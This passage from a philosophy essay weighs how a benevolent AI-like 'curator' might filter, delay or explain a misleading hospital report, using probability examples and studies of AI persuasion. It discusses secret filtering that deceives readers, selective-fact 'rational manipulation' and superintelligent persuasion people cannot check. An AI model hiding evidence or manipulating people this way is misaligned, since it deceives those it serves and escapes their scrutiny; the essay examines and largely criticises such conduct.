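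How large this effect would be is an empirical question. People who didn't have to deal with misleading reports might think harder about the rest. Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* examines the related worry that nudging someone undermines her ability to reason well, but an effect on one decision wouldn't prove a lasting loss. Researchers could test for a lasting loss by filtering what volunteers read for a year, then asking them and a group who had read without a filter to assess misleading studies.

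The loss may also not be an injustice in Riley's sense, which concerns relative disadvantage. A filter that weakened everyone's reasoning equally would leave nobody worse off than their neighbours. But the loss would probably be unequal, because older people would have learned to judge evidence before the filter existed, children would grow up with it, and the engineers who maintained the curator might see everything it filtered out. Even an equal loss would be a reason against the filter, whether or not it was unjust.

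### A curator that trains its readers

A better curator might try to make itself unnecessary. It could teach people to assess evidence, let them practise on misleading reports from the past, and gradually remove its filters as they improved. Bishop's point that limiting people's thinking now may strengthen it later and the comparison with medicine that makes a patient feel worse before she gets better both seem to fit this curator well.

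Such a curator would largely answer Riley, at least if the training worked. But it would still have to decide when each reader was ready for unfiltered evidence. It could not wait until evidence no longer misled her, because training could teach her to ask which patients a hospital treats but could not protect her from a small trial that gave a misleading result by chance. The curator would therefore have to remove the filter once she reasoned well enough, even though this would sometimes make her less accurate. It would also have to test her reasoning, not whether she agreed with its conclusions.

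A test of reasoning raises a separate problem, because it makes people earn access to evidence. Several American states used to require voters to pass a literacy test, and officials used the tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Even an honest test would have been objectionable, because the right to vote shouldn't depend on how well someone reads. If people have a claim to judge evidence simply because they are thinking beings, as Nagel believes, the curator can't make them pass a test first. If a reader had to pass an exam to see the hospital's report, her access would depend on her abilities, as appraisal respect does, and she would have no access if she failed.

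The curator could instead remove its filters on a date announced in advance, whatever anyone's scores. Most countries treat children this way, making them adults at eighteen without an exam. The curator could then release everything it had hidden, giving readers the access that jurors have after a trial. Adults would still have a complaint about the time before that date, because they didn't choose to take the course, and it would be much more serious after ten years than after two weeks. The curator could avoid this complaint by offering the course only to people who wanted it.

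## Secret and announced filtering

People who sign up for such a course know that the curator is filtering what they read. The curator could also filter in secret, or announce its filter to everybody without asking whether they want one. An announced filter is still paternalistic, because people haven't consented to it. But the announcement changes what they can conclude when they hear nothing, and the curator doesn't need to deceive them.

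### What silence means when people know the rule

Suppose the curator announces how it will handle any hospital report of extra deaths among patients who received a treatment. It will hide the report if the treatment is safe and publish it if the treatment is unsafe. A reader thinks the treatment is safe with probability 0.8. She knows that a hospital has been counting deaths, and she sees no report.

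If the treatment is safe, she was certain to see nothing, because either the hospital found no extra deaths or the curator hid the report. If it is unsafe, the hospital had a 0.6 chance of finding extra deaths and the curator would have published the result, so she had a 0.4 chance of seeing nothing. Seeing nothing is therefore 2.5 times as likely if the treatment is safe. Her odds that it is safe rise from 4:1 to 10:1, a probability of 0.91.

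A less trusting reader thinks the filter is as likely to be dishonest as honest, and that a dishonest one would hide every damaging report. If the treatment is unsafe, she expects silence with probability 0.4 from an honest filter and 1 from a dishonest one, or 0.7 on average. Silence therefore raises her odds that the treatment is safe to about 5.7 to 1, a probability of 0.85. A reader who is sure that the filter is dishonest learns nothing from silence and stays at 0.8.

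The announced filter works as testimony. What the curator publishes depends on what it knows about the treatment, so a reader who knows the rule can infer some of that knowledge from what is published and what is not. A trusting reader's expected squared error is therefore 0.073 with this filter, compared with 0.140 if she read every report and weighed it correctly. Her error would be lower still if the curator told her directly that the treatment was safe. Silence is weaker evidence of safety, because she would also hear nothing if the treatment were unsafe and the hospital had found no extra deaths.

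What people should conclude from a message depends on how its content was selected as well as on the content itself. Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If she had picked those three flips in advance, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89. If she was reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is about 0.06. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky adds that the moment a one-sided speaker stops is also evidence, because it shows he has no more points to make.

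People can also take silence as a bad sign. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyses a seller who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. Suppose products range in quality from 1 to 10. The seller of a 10 will say so. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has a 9 at best, so the seller of a 9 speaks up too, and so on down the scale. Buyers end up assuming that anything a seller withholds is unfavourable, so the seller's best strategy is to disclose everything.

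Milgrom's argument assumes that buyers can detect concealment. Here, readers can't tell whether the curator hid a report or the hospital had nothing to report, so even the most suspicious reader stays at 0.8 instead of falling below it.

### Knowledge under a secret filter

People who don't know about a filter also draw conclusions from silence. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, discuss his five conditions for it to be reliable. Roughly, a source that covers the subject reliably must have had enough time to report and stayed silent, and the person must be someone its reports would reach. In a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly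 in the past two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news media had paid little attention.

Now suppose the curator's filter is secret. A reader who thinks hospitals' findings always reach her will infer from silence that the hospital found no extra deaths, and her confidence that the treatment is safe will rise to 0.89. In fact, the hospital did find extra deaths. But she is right that she would have heard about them if the treatment were dangerous, because the curator would have published the report. With this filter, silence is a reliable sign that the treatment is safe, even though it doesn't reliably show what hospitals have found.

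With more hospitals, she could become almost certain that the treatment is safe, for example if twenty had counted deaths independently and she had heard nothing from any of them. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, have some reason to say that she would then know it is safe. A similar case is a man whose clock has stopped, but whose neighbour secretly sets it to the right time whenever the man is about to look. He is badly mistaken about the clock, yet it seems natural to say that he knows the time.

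The objection is that her reasoning relies on a false assumption. She thinks none of the twenty hospitals found extra deaths, but about four would have found them by chance even though the treatment was safe. Many philosophers deny that anyone can gain knowledge by reasoning from a falsehood in this way. The falsehood was also unnecessary. If the curator had published all twenty results, four alarming and sixteen reassuring, a correct reasoner would have reached a probability above 0.999 that the treatment was safe and would also have been right about the hospitals.

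In *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, Miller and Record (2013) argue that when search engines and social media secretly filter what a person sees, her beliefs are less justified than they would be if she knew how the filter worked or also used other sources. In their view, a justified believer has done what she reasonably could to find out whether her information is biased or incomplete. They quote the writer Eli Pariser, who asked two friends to search for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill. One got news and the other got investment information, so comparing their screens revealed that something was sorting their results. Comparing screens would not expose a secret filter that showed everyone the same thing.

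If readers can't detect the curator's filtering, they can't be blamed for failing to check for it. They may be as responsible as anyone in their position could be and still be worse off than people who know about the filter, which is the comparison that matters to Miller and Record.

Some philosophers think that a person can lose knowledge because of evidence around her that she has never seen. In a well-known example by Gilbert Harman, a woman reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated, but everyone else has heard a false official denial. Harman thought she didn't know about the assassination, even though she hadn't heard the denial. Madison, in *On Social Defeat*, argues that existing theories can explain such cases without a special kind of social obstacle to knowledge. Harman's example oddly implies that the curator would threaten a reader's knowledge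 less by hiding the hospital's report from everyone than by hiding it only from her, because in the first case the people around her wouldn't have the evidence against her belief.

She plausibly knows that the treatment is safe, but she doesn't know what the evidence looks like or why she is right. Her knowledge is also fragile, because learning about the filter would give her a reason to doubt it.

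### Whether knowledge survives the announcement

Joshi explains this sort of doubt with a jar of 100 red and blue marbles. Somebody shakes the jar, takes ten marbles from the top and finds that eight are blue. She can be fairly confident that most of the marbles are blue, until she learns that the red ones are heavier and tend to sink. A magnet that offset this by pulling the red ones up would restore her confidence, but only if she knew about it. People who learn that the curator removes alarming reports likewise know that their evidence is lopsided, and they can keep their confidence only if they also have good reason to think that the missing reports were misleading.

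Philosophers disagree about how much people need to see for themselves. Joshi and Ava Thomas Wright argue that because laypeople can't tell which objections are good, they are entitled to trust scientists only if nobody censors any objections, even bad ones. Joshi adds that scientists must also answer them. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that people who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer either. He adapts an idea of Goldberg's and thinks it is enough for laypeople to be justified in believing that experts would have dealt with any objection worth answering and changed their minds if it was good enough, and that such a change would have made the news.

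Levy accepts that this leaves gaps. If climate scientists changed their estimate of the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98 degrees, hardly anyone would report it. Someone who relies on his principle to dismiss good objections to bad science may also not notice the mistake. But he thinks people's beliefs can survive some censorship they know about, provided they justifiably believe that experts have considered and rejected the censored objections.

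This allows for an announced filter only if experts other than the curator see the hidden reports and the public hears about it when those experts change their minds, even if the curator disagrees with them. Like the change in the climate estimate, a very rare side effect might be too minor to make the news, so readers couldn't conclude from silence that there was none.

### When an omission becomes deception

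Aird gives the example of someone who is asked where the nearest toilet is and says it is just round the corner, without mentioning that it is closed. The answer is true but misleading, because people expect an answer to include obviously relevant facts. Withholding information from someone who has no such expectation may leave her ignorant without deceiving her. For example, a doctor who doesn't tell a stranger on a train about a new study isn't deceiving the stranger.

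The curator's readers are more like the person looking for a toilet. If they believe that important medical findings reach them, hiding the hospital's report leads them to think there isn't one. The curator may not be trying to make them believe this, since it cares only about their belief in the treatment. But it knows they will, and it could correct them by mentioning the filter. Keeping quiet about the filter so that people keep taking silence to mean there is nothing to report is deceptive, even if every sentence the curator publishes is true.

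Direct questions make deception harder to avoid when the filter is secret. Sooner or later somebody will ask whether the curator hides medical reports. The curator can lie, or it can refuse to answer, which would make people suspicious and give the secret away. If the filter has been announced, the curator can say yes. It can also decline to say whether it has hidden a report about a particular treatment, because people already know that it sometimes hides reports.

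### Insults that nobody notices

Two accounts of why filtering might be insulting also differ on secret filtering. Quong thinks the insult lies in a low opinion that motivates the act, while Cornell thinks it lies in what the act expresses. Suppose the curator hides a report because it thinks people would handle it badly, and nobody ever finds out. On Quong's account, the curator has still insulted them. On Cornell's account, it isn't clear that it has, since an act seems to express something only if somebody could take it that way.

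A defender of Cornell's account can answer that a possible audience is enough. A rude letter is rude even if its author locks it in a drawer, because anyone who read it would see what it meant. One can doubt, though, that an unread letter has insulted anybody yet. Also, how people would react to a secret filter depends on how much they discovered. They might be offended to learn that the curator had hidden a report about deaths, but stop being offended when they learned that it was protecting patients' privacy.

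Quong's account faces the opposite objection, that a low opinion of someone does no harm if nobody hears about it. The natural reply is that the curator acts on its opinion. Suppose a man secretly opens his adult daughter's post and burns any letter he thinks she is too foolish to read sensibly. Even if he dies without telling anyone, he has treated her like a child.

His low opinion of her makes his conduct worse, but he would also have wronged her if he had thought her perfectly sensible and burned only letters that would have misled any sensible person. Kitsik's explanation for both cases is that people are entitled to govern how they form their beliefs, much as they are entitled to decide what happens to their bodies. On this view, there is a reason not to interfere if people who found out could reasonably think the interference violated that entitlement. The reason holds even if they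 never find out and the interferer doesn't think badly of them. Kitsik adds that this reason can be outweighed. Jurors might reasonably feel that a judge who withholds evidence has violated their entitlement, yet be unreasonable to conclude that he shouldn't have withheld it.

Announcing the filter doesn't change the curator's opinion of its readers, so it makes no difference on Quong's account. On Cornell's, announcing it may make the insult worse because people would know about it. A curator could therefore argue that secrecy is kinder, but secrecy would spare people's feelings only by deceiving them about the filter. The curator would also be deciding for them that they were better off not knowing what it thought of them.

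### The puzzle of who should filter

So far the curator has been benevolent and usually right. Aird's puzzle about Covid-19 misinformation concerns institutions that may be neither, and policies such as banning people who spread false claims. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. There is some reason to use epistemically paternalistic policies against misinformation and conspiracy theories about Covid-19.
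2. Those who carry out such policies should be well placed to act reliably in people's epistemic interests.
3. Only institutions like governments and large corporations could make the policies effective.
4. These institutions are not well placed to act reliably in people's epistemic interests.
5. So the policies can't be put into practice.
6. So the misinformation can't be combated effectively.

The second premise is about what the role requires. Similarly, somebody who takes a job collecting rubbish should have the means to collect it. Aird supports the fourth premise with a whistleblower's evidence that Facebook knew its algorithm was pushing users towards radical views and didn't fix it, and with governments' use of manipulated evidence to justify the Iraq War. Social media companies also have a financial interest in keeping people on their sites. One study found that false stories were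 70% more likely than true ones to be retweeted on Twitter.

Aird also imagines a government that takes censorship powers during a pandemic, uses them well, and beats the disease. Soon afterwards it becomes corrupt and uses the same powers to silence journalists who report the corruption. One could object that this later censorship isn't epistemic paternalism, because it isn't meant to benefit anyone as a knower. Aird compares this objection to saying that an alcoholic who starts injecting alcohol no longer has a drinking problem. The later abuse depended on powers that the government had acquired for a paternalistic purpose.

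The final steps of the puzzle go further than its premises support. The premises show at most that these institutions shouldn't carry out the policies, not that they can't. They also don't show that nothing else would work, and Aird mentions independent fact-checkers as a possible alternative. But the main worry remains, and it would apply to a real curator whose owners or software might change.

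Aird adds that the policies may never be both usable and needed. Conspiracy theories flourish when institutions are untrustworthy, but then the institutions can't be trusted to suppress them. If the institutions are trustworthy, there are probably fewer conspiracy theories to suppress. An announced filter has a similar problem. People who distrust the curator learn nothing from its silence, and those who trust it would believe it if it simply said a treatment was safe, so it hardly needs to hide anything from them.

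The fourth premise describes current institutions. Safeguards might make it less true, and might also let people tell whether it is true of the curator.

### Published rules, logs, appeals and archives

Publishing the rules is the easiest safeguard. It lets people criticise the rules and work out what silence means, as the reader who reached 0.91 did, but it doesn't let them check that the curator follows the rules. The rules also have to be fairly precise, since nobody can calculate anything from a promise to remove misleading material. But precise rules also help people who want to mislead the public word their claims to get past the filter.

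A log of what the curator has withheld would reveal more. The table below shows what three readers should conclude when the curator has published no damaging report about the treatment. All three started at 0.8 and trust the log.

| What the reader thinks of the filter | No log | Log lists a withheld report | Log lists nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Even odds of being honest | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
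| Hides every damaging report | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

A reader who trusts the filter and sees an entry in the log becomes certain that the treatment is safe, because an honest curator hides a damaging report only when it is. If she distrusts the filter, her confidence that the treatment is safe falls to 0.57, as it would if she had read the report and weighed it correctly. So the log cancels the effect of hiding the report on readers who distrust the filter.

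The log also lets readers detect concealment, as Milgrom's buyers can. A suspicious reader who sees the entry will assume the worst. The curator would then do better to publish the report and explain that the patients were already very ill, which would bring the reader back to 0.8. With enough suspicious readers, a detailed log could end most withholding without any rule against it.

A log that gave only monthly totals for each subject would do much less harm. It would show if the number of hidden reports about vaccines had risen from 10 a month to 1,000, but wouldn't draw attention to any particular vaccine. Either kind of log is useful only if the curator can't leave things out of it. Hospitals could register each report with an independent office before sending it to the curator, so that anyone could compare the number registered with the number published. Medical researchers already register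 clinical trials in advance, partly so that others will notice if the results never appear.

A reader can't appeal against an omission she has never heard of, so without a detailed log most appeals would come from authors whose reports were hidden. Those appeals would still be useful, because the hospital's doctors know how they counted the deaths and may have noticed something the curator missed. But authors who are indifferent, or afraid of losing the curator's goodwill, won't appeal. Successful appeals would therefore reveal some mistakes, but estimating the total would take a random audit.

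Someone other than the curator would have to decide the appeals, and these judges would need to read the reports. If there are only a few judges, this would reduce secrecy very little. Delay is a bigger problem, because a report released after a six-month appeal can't help a patient who had the treatment in the meantime. Publishing every report while its appeal was pending would avoid the delay, but it would also let any author defeat the filter for months by appealing.

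An independent archive of everything the curator had withheld would allow the most thorough checks. Readers could see whether the reports really were misleading, and scientists could return to them when new evidence appeared. But if anyone could use the archive, the curator could not hide the reports from people who cared enough to look, and its filter would mainly affect people who trusted it or had no time to check. Those who distrusted the curator most would probably read the archive first and tell others about the most alarming reports, perhaps without the explanations.

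The archive could instead admit only qualified researchers. They would supply the outside scrutiny that Levy's argument requires, and most of the public would still not see the reports. But the researchers would need to be free to say publicly that the curator was wrong, and to quote the evidence. In doing so, they would reveal some of what the curator had hidden, including a few reports that really were misleading, because the researchers would sometimes be mistaken. Letting them speak only when the curator agreed would prevent those mistakes, but it would also make the archive useless as a check on the curator.

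## Whether explaining is more respectful than withholding

If the curator published the hospital's report of extra deaths and explained that the patients had already been very ill, nobody would need a log, an appeal or an archive to find the report. But the explanation only works if people listen to it. Some philosophers also think that giving people good reasons can be disrespectful.

### Whether people listen

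People who believe conspiracy theories are a hard test for explanation, because psychologists have often assumed that counterevidence barely changes their minds. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model reduced such beliefs substantially, with effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. The effect was still there two months later. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 American adults, to find out why the conversations worked.

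Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. A model condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an AI model that argued against it, and rated their confidence again. Average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment, which used GPT-4, and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second, which used GPT-5.2. Among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, it changed by only 1.4 points.

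The researchers also varied the first experiment's conversations, usually by changing one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gives replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
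| AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning did clearly worse. The experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than about six points, so telling people what the AI is trying to do may weaken the effect somewhat, but it doesn't eliminate it.

In the second experiment, a single written message that answered the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. This is encouraging for the curator, which could more easily print a paragraph beside a report than discuss the report with everyone. Even people whose trust in AI was well below average moved by about 10.7 points. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and others, in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much.

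Even so, the average participant in the second experiment finished at 65.9, still closer to believing the theory than to rejecting it. Only 23% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. The volunteers were also better educated and less religious than Americans in general. Nobody compared them with people who had never heard of the theory, a comparison the curator would need before it could say that explaining works as well as withholding. The curator's task would be easier in one respect, because the hospital's readers would get the report and the explanation together, before they had made up their minds.

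### Facts and apparent facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion on a much larger scale, with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. In each conversation, a model tried to persuade the participant of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, which were balanced between left and right.

Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values moved opinion less than either. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

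Many of the extra claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

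The curator could therefore probably stick to the truth without becoming less convincing. But these results also make the conspiracy experiments look like weaker evidence of good reasoning, because people respond to things that merely look like evidence as well as to evidence itself. A listener who is partly persuaded by an argument in which a third of the claims are wrong can't have checked it very carefully.

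The effects also faded faster than in the conspiracy experiments. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained only 36% to 42% of the original change. If the effect of explaining the hospital's report faded like this while people still remembered the deaths, the curator would have to repeat the explanation.

We can't tell from any of this how persuasive a superintelligence would be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is already more persuasive than experts in one setting. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be about 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also mention theories that there is a hard limit to how far people can be persuaded, and they doubt that many people would sit through long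 political discussions outside an experiment. A superintelligence might reach such a limit, or it might find far more persuasive arguments than any present model has.

### The father who brings too many reasons

Persuading someone with facts can still be a way of taking over their decision. *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (Tsai 2014) describes a father, Peter, whose daughter Claire has a month to choose between law school and a PhD in philosophy. Peter doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he gives her income statistics, job placement data and testimonials about the climate for women in each profession. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to her changing his mind.

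Peter doesn't lie to Claire or threaten her. Tsai nevertheless thinks he treats her paternalistically, because his behaviour meets three conditions that are jointly sufficient:

1. Distrust: he doubts her ability to gather and weigh evidence for herself in a way that serves her wellbeing.
2. Expression: he conveys this doubt to her, directly or indirectly.
3. Intrusion: he interrupts her deliberation and so prevents the independent thinking that would make the decision fully hers.

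A note beside the hospital's report could meet all three. The curator adds the note because it expects some readers to misjudge the deaths, the note reveals that expectation, and a reader is told what to think of the figures before she can wonder about them. The curator could reduce the intrusion by printing the explanation after the figures, or by asking which patients the hospital treated and letting her look up the answer. But some readers would stop at the figures, and a patient who has to decide tomorrow has less time than Claire to work things out herself.

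Even by Tsai's standards, withholding leaves a person less room to deliberate than explaining does. Claire can set aside her father's statistics and spend the month talking to philosophers, but someone who doesn't know about the hospital's report can't deliberate about it at all.

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionably paternalistic, but disagrees about why. Tsai thinks it undermines the value of a person's life, while Davis thinks it is wrong because it is contrary to her will. The difference would matter if Claire had asked her father for everything he could find. Her decision might still have been less independent as a result, but it is hard to see how he would have wronged her. If she had asked him to say nothing for a week, even one tactful statistic would have been an intrusion.

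If Davis is right, the curator should ask people how they want to receive misleading evidence. Some would want the explanation first, and others would want to try the puzzle themselves. The curator would still need a default for people who hadn't answered, but those people could easily change it because they would know that the report existed.

In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. This seems to fit the curator better than Peter, who may care mostly about Claire's career. Bondy also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. This is plausible, because someone who gives reasons for one side and refuses to hear any for the other does only half of what reasoning together involves. If so, the case shows that people can misuse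 reasons, which is less surprising than the claim that good persuasion is paternalistic.

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, answers Tsai by treating each of the three conditions as a matter of degree. Anyone who offers a reason must suppose that the other person may have missed something. If Peter had thought only that Claire might have overlooked one article about law school, mentioned it tentatively and listened to her reply, he would still have felt some distrust, conveyed it and intervened, but few people would object. Most explanations of hospital statistics could be like this.

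### Refusing to explain

Galley also argues that failing to offer reasons can be paternalistic. In his example, David, a professor who lectures on vaccine misinformation, meets a pregnant waitress called Rebecca. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready for his lecture but decides she is a lost cause and doesn't share it with her.

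David hasn't interfered with anything, and Galley accepts that he isn't acting for Rebecca's good. So this isn't epistemic paternalism as defined here, and it counts as paternalism only on Shiffrin's broader account. The complaint holds whether or not we call it paternalism, because David has decided that Rebecca can't respond to reasons and treats her as someone to manage. Galley thinks he should assume that she has made a mistake, perhaps by relying on poor sources, rather than that she can't judge the matter.

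The conspiracy experiments suggest that David is also wrong about the facts. Believers became less sure of their theories when they heard the evidence, even if people close to them supported those theories. One conversation probably wouldn't fully persuade Rebecca, but the average believer changed her mind enough that nobody should assume in advance that explaining to Rebecca is useless. A curator that hides the hospital's report because it assumes its readers can't be persuaded should have tried explaining it to some of them first.

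Trying to explain can sometimes hurt someone. Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* considers beliefs that people keep largely for personal reasons, such as their friendships, and that they or their friends also take as a sign of good judgment. A persuader can ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive. Pointing them out is uncivil, because it suggests that the person never really followed the evidence. The remaining choice is to influence those reasons without saying so, which is manipulative. If Rebecca's closest friends all distrust vaccines, David could give her excellent evidence and still fail to notice what she would lose by accepting it.

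Marshall favours persuasion on the whole and thinks these faults can be outweighed. But even when the disrespect is justified, the persuader may still owe something, perhaps an apology. Fully informed consent can remove the disrespect altogether. This supports asking Rebecca whether she would like to talk about it, but gives much less support to hiding the report from her, because people whose friends share a belief still have to make decisions about their own children.

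### Sound arguments and selected ones

A superintelligence might be able to find an argument that would change anyone's mind about anything. Whether that is worrying depends partly on the kind of argument.

In logic, a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so its conclusion must be true. A curator that used only sound arguments could therefore never argue anyone into a falsehood. But people can seldom prove what they disagree about. They usually have to weigh evidence, and carefully selected true evidence can support a false conclusion.

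Suppose twenty independent facts bear on whether a treatment is safe. Twelve of them each double the odds that it is, and the other eight halve them. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all twenty will reach 16 to 1 that the treatment is safe. If a persuader instead shows her only five of the unfavourable facts, she will reach 32 to 1 that it isn't. Everything she read was true, and she weighed it correctly if she had no reason to suspect the selection.

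A benevolent curator would select facts only to support what it believed to be true. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) argues that this can still wrong the listener. In the paper's example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her position, but she deliberately doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be mistaken to doubt it.

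Breakey uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where someone argues for a conclusion she sincerely believes and can justify, but suppresses a true fact because it might mislead her listener, who has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Burying the fact in small print so that the listener won't notice it also counts. Leaving it out because time is short doesn't, though that excuse weakens as the conversation goes on.

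Breakey thinks Anna disrespects Bob's consent, his reasoning and his control over his own life. Her method also fails what he calls a "sunlight test", because it works only while Bob doesn't know about it. By contrast, the AI in the conspiracy experiments was still persuasive when participants knew what it was trying to do.

Suppose a reader asks the curator whether the treatment is safe. The curator says yes and describes three large trials that found no problem, but leaves out the hospital's report to avoid misleading her. If its filter is secret, it has done what Anna did. If it has announced the filter, the reader's position is more like a juror's, and Breakey's charge no longer applies, though he notes that such conduct may be wrong for other reasons.

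Manipulation in the more familiar sense doesn't need good arguments. The curator might know that a woman hates being left out and mention, truthfully, that all her neighbours have had the treatment. The remark may be some evidence that the treatment is safe, but the curator chose it because she hates being left out, and would have made it even if the neighbours had known nothing about medicine.

### Arguments nobody can resist or check

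Someone who follows the proof that there is no largest prime number can't help accepting it, but she isn't being coerced, because she can check each step and might have noticed if one were wrong. So an argument isn't objectionable just because people can't resist it, but it becomes objectionable when they would have found a bad argument equally irresistible.

Suppose a person accepts 80% of the arguments she hears for true conclusions and 20% of those for false ones. When an argument convinces her, she should multiply her odds that its conclusion is true by four. A superintelligence could be so persuasive that she would accept 99% of its arguments for true conclusions and 98% of those for false ones. She should then multiply her odds by only about 1.01 when it convinces her. Even if its argument seemed clear to her, her conviction would be almost no evidence that the conclusion was true.

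She could still end up with true beliefs if the curator argued only for truths, but she would owe them to its honesty, just as if it had stated its conclusion without giving reasons. The curator would only appear to reason with her, because her judgment would no longer help separate good arguments from bad ones. She would also probably think she had worked the matter out herself, which people who take an expert's word usually don't.

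The curator could break the argument into steps small enough for her to test, give her time, and let human experts or an independent AI system look for mistakes. If she still couldn't check it, the curator could tell her so and offer its conclusion as advice. She could then decide how far to trust the curator, which she can at least partly investigate, for example by checking its eclipse predictions.

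A superintelligence could also listen to the person it is advising. Galley thinks persuasion becomes objectionable when it leaves the other person no room to argue back, and that Peter's refusal to hear Claire's reasons is much of what is wrong with his behaviour. A superintelligence would rarely lose an argument about medical statistics, but it could still be open to correction, because the person may know something it doesn't, such as that her father reacted badly to a similar drug or that the hospital changed its admission rules last spring.

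Holding back is sometimes the most respectful thing a very persuasive curator could do. If it could talk any atheist into religion and any believer out of it, people might reasonably prefer that it lay out the main arguments on each side and keep its best argument until they asked. They would know that the argument existed and could ask for it at any time, whereas readers don't have that choice when the curator hides the hospital's report.

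Even a restrained curator could cause problems if it were the only source of arguments. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna worries that persuasive AI will let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political issues. The curator could dominate that market without hiding anything, because its explanations were better and quicker to find than anyone else's. In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that rational persuasion can share the features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong, and that online platforms make this especially likely. Explaining the hospital's report is better than hiding it, but readers would still need somewhere else to ask questions.

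### Comparing the options

The table compares the curator's options for handling the hospital's report. The treatment is safe, and a reader starts with a probability of 0.8 that it is. For each option, the table gives her final probability if she weighs evidence correctly and if she squares its strength, as the overreacting reader did earlier. It assumes that readers take in any explanation and conclude nothing from silence. The warning label says that the report is misleading but gives no reason, and readers think the curator is twice as likely to use this label when the treatment is safe as when it is dangerous.

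| Option | Careful reader | Reader who overreacts | What it implies about the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 0.57 | 0.31 | She can do without a fact the curator knows |
| Report with explanation | 0.80 | 0.80 | She may have missed something but can understand it |
| Report with warning label | 0.73 | 0.47 | She should take the curator's word for it |
| Delay | 0.80 until release | 0.80 until release | She can wait |
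| Withholding | 0.80 | 0.80 | The evidence isn't hers to judge |

Full disclosure should include an explanation, even though publishing the report alone sounds like the most respectful option because the curator adds and removes nothing. The curator knows that the patients were already very ill. If it keeps this to itself, it lets the reader be misled by figures it could have explained in a sentence.

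A warning label lets readers keep the evidence, but it helps only as much as they trust the curator. The conspiracy experiments roughly indicate how weak a bare verdict can be. When the AI said the theory was false but gave no facts or reasoning, belief fell by about a third as much as in the standard conversation. A label might have even less effect, because the AI in that version also told stories and appealed to people's feelings.

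Delay is reasonable when the curator needs time to find out why the deaths occurred. A reader with no decision to make loses little if the report arrives on Friday with an explanation rather than on Tuesday without one, especially if the curator tells her on Tuesday that it is coming. But for a patient who will have the treatment on Wednesday, delaying the report until Friday is as bad as withholding it.

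On this one question, explaining can at best match withholding for accuracy, and it will do worse if some people ignore the explanation. If one reader in ten ignores it, the average squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.05 among careful readers and to 0.08 among those who overreact. Those errors are still far lower than the 0.18 and 0.48 that result from giving readers the report alone.

Explaining mostly helps in other ways. Readers learn things they can use on other questions, and doctors can correct the curator if it has misdescribed the patients. Fratantonio argues that strongly paternalistic practices may give people true beliefs and even knowledge, but that we shouldn't expect them to make people better reasoners.

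The curator should explain the report if it can. If it needs a few days, and nobody has to decide in the meantime, it should announce a delay. If no explanation exists, it should publish the report with whatever other evidence it has and state its own conclusion plainly. Publishing the report with an unexplained warning is worse than that, but better than publishing the report alone. Withholding is the worst option, even though it leaves readers with accurate beliefs, because it is the only one that permanently denies them the evidence.

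### When withholding could still be defended

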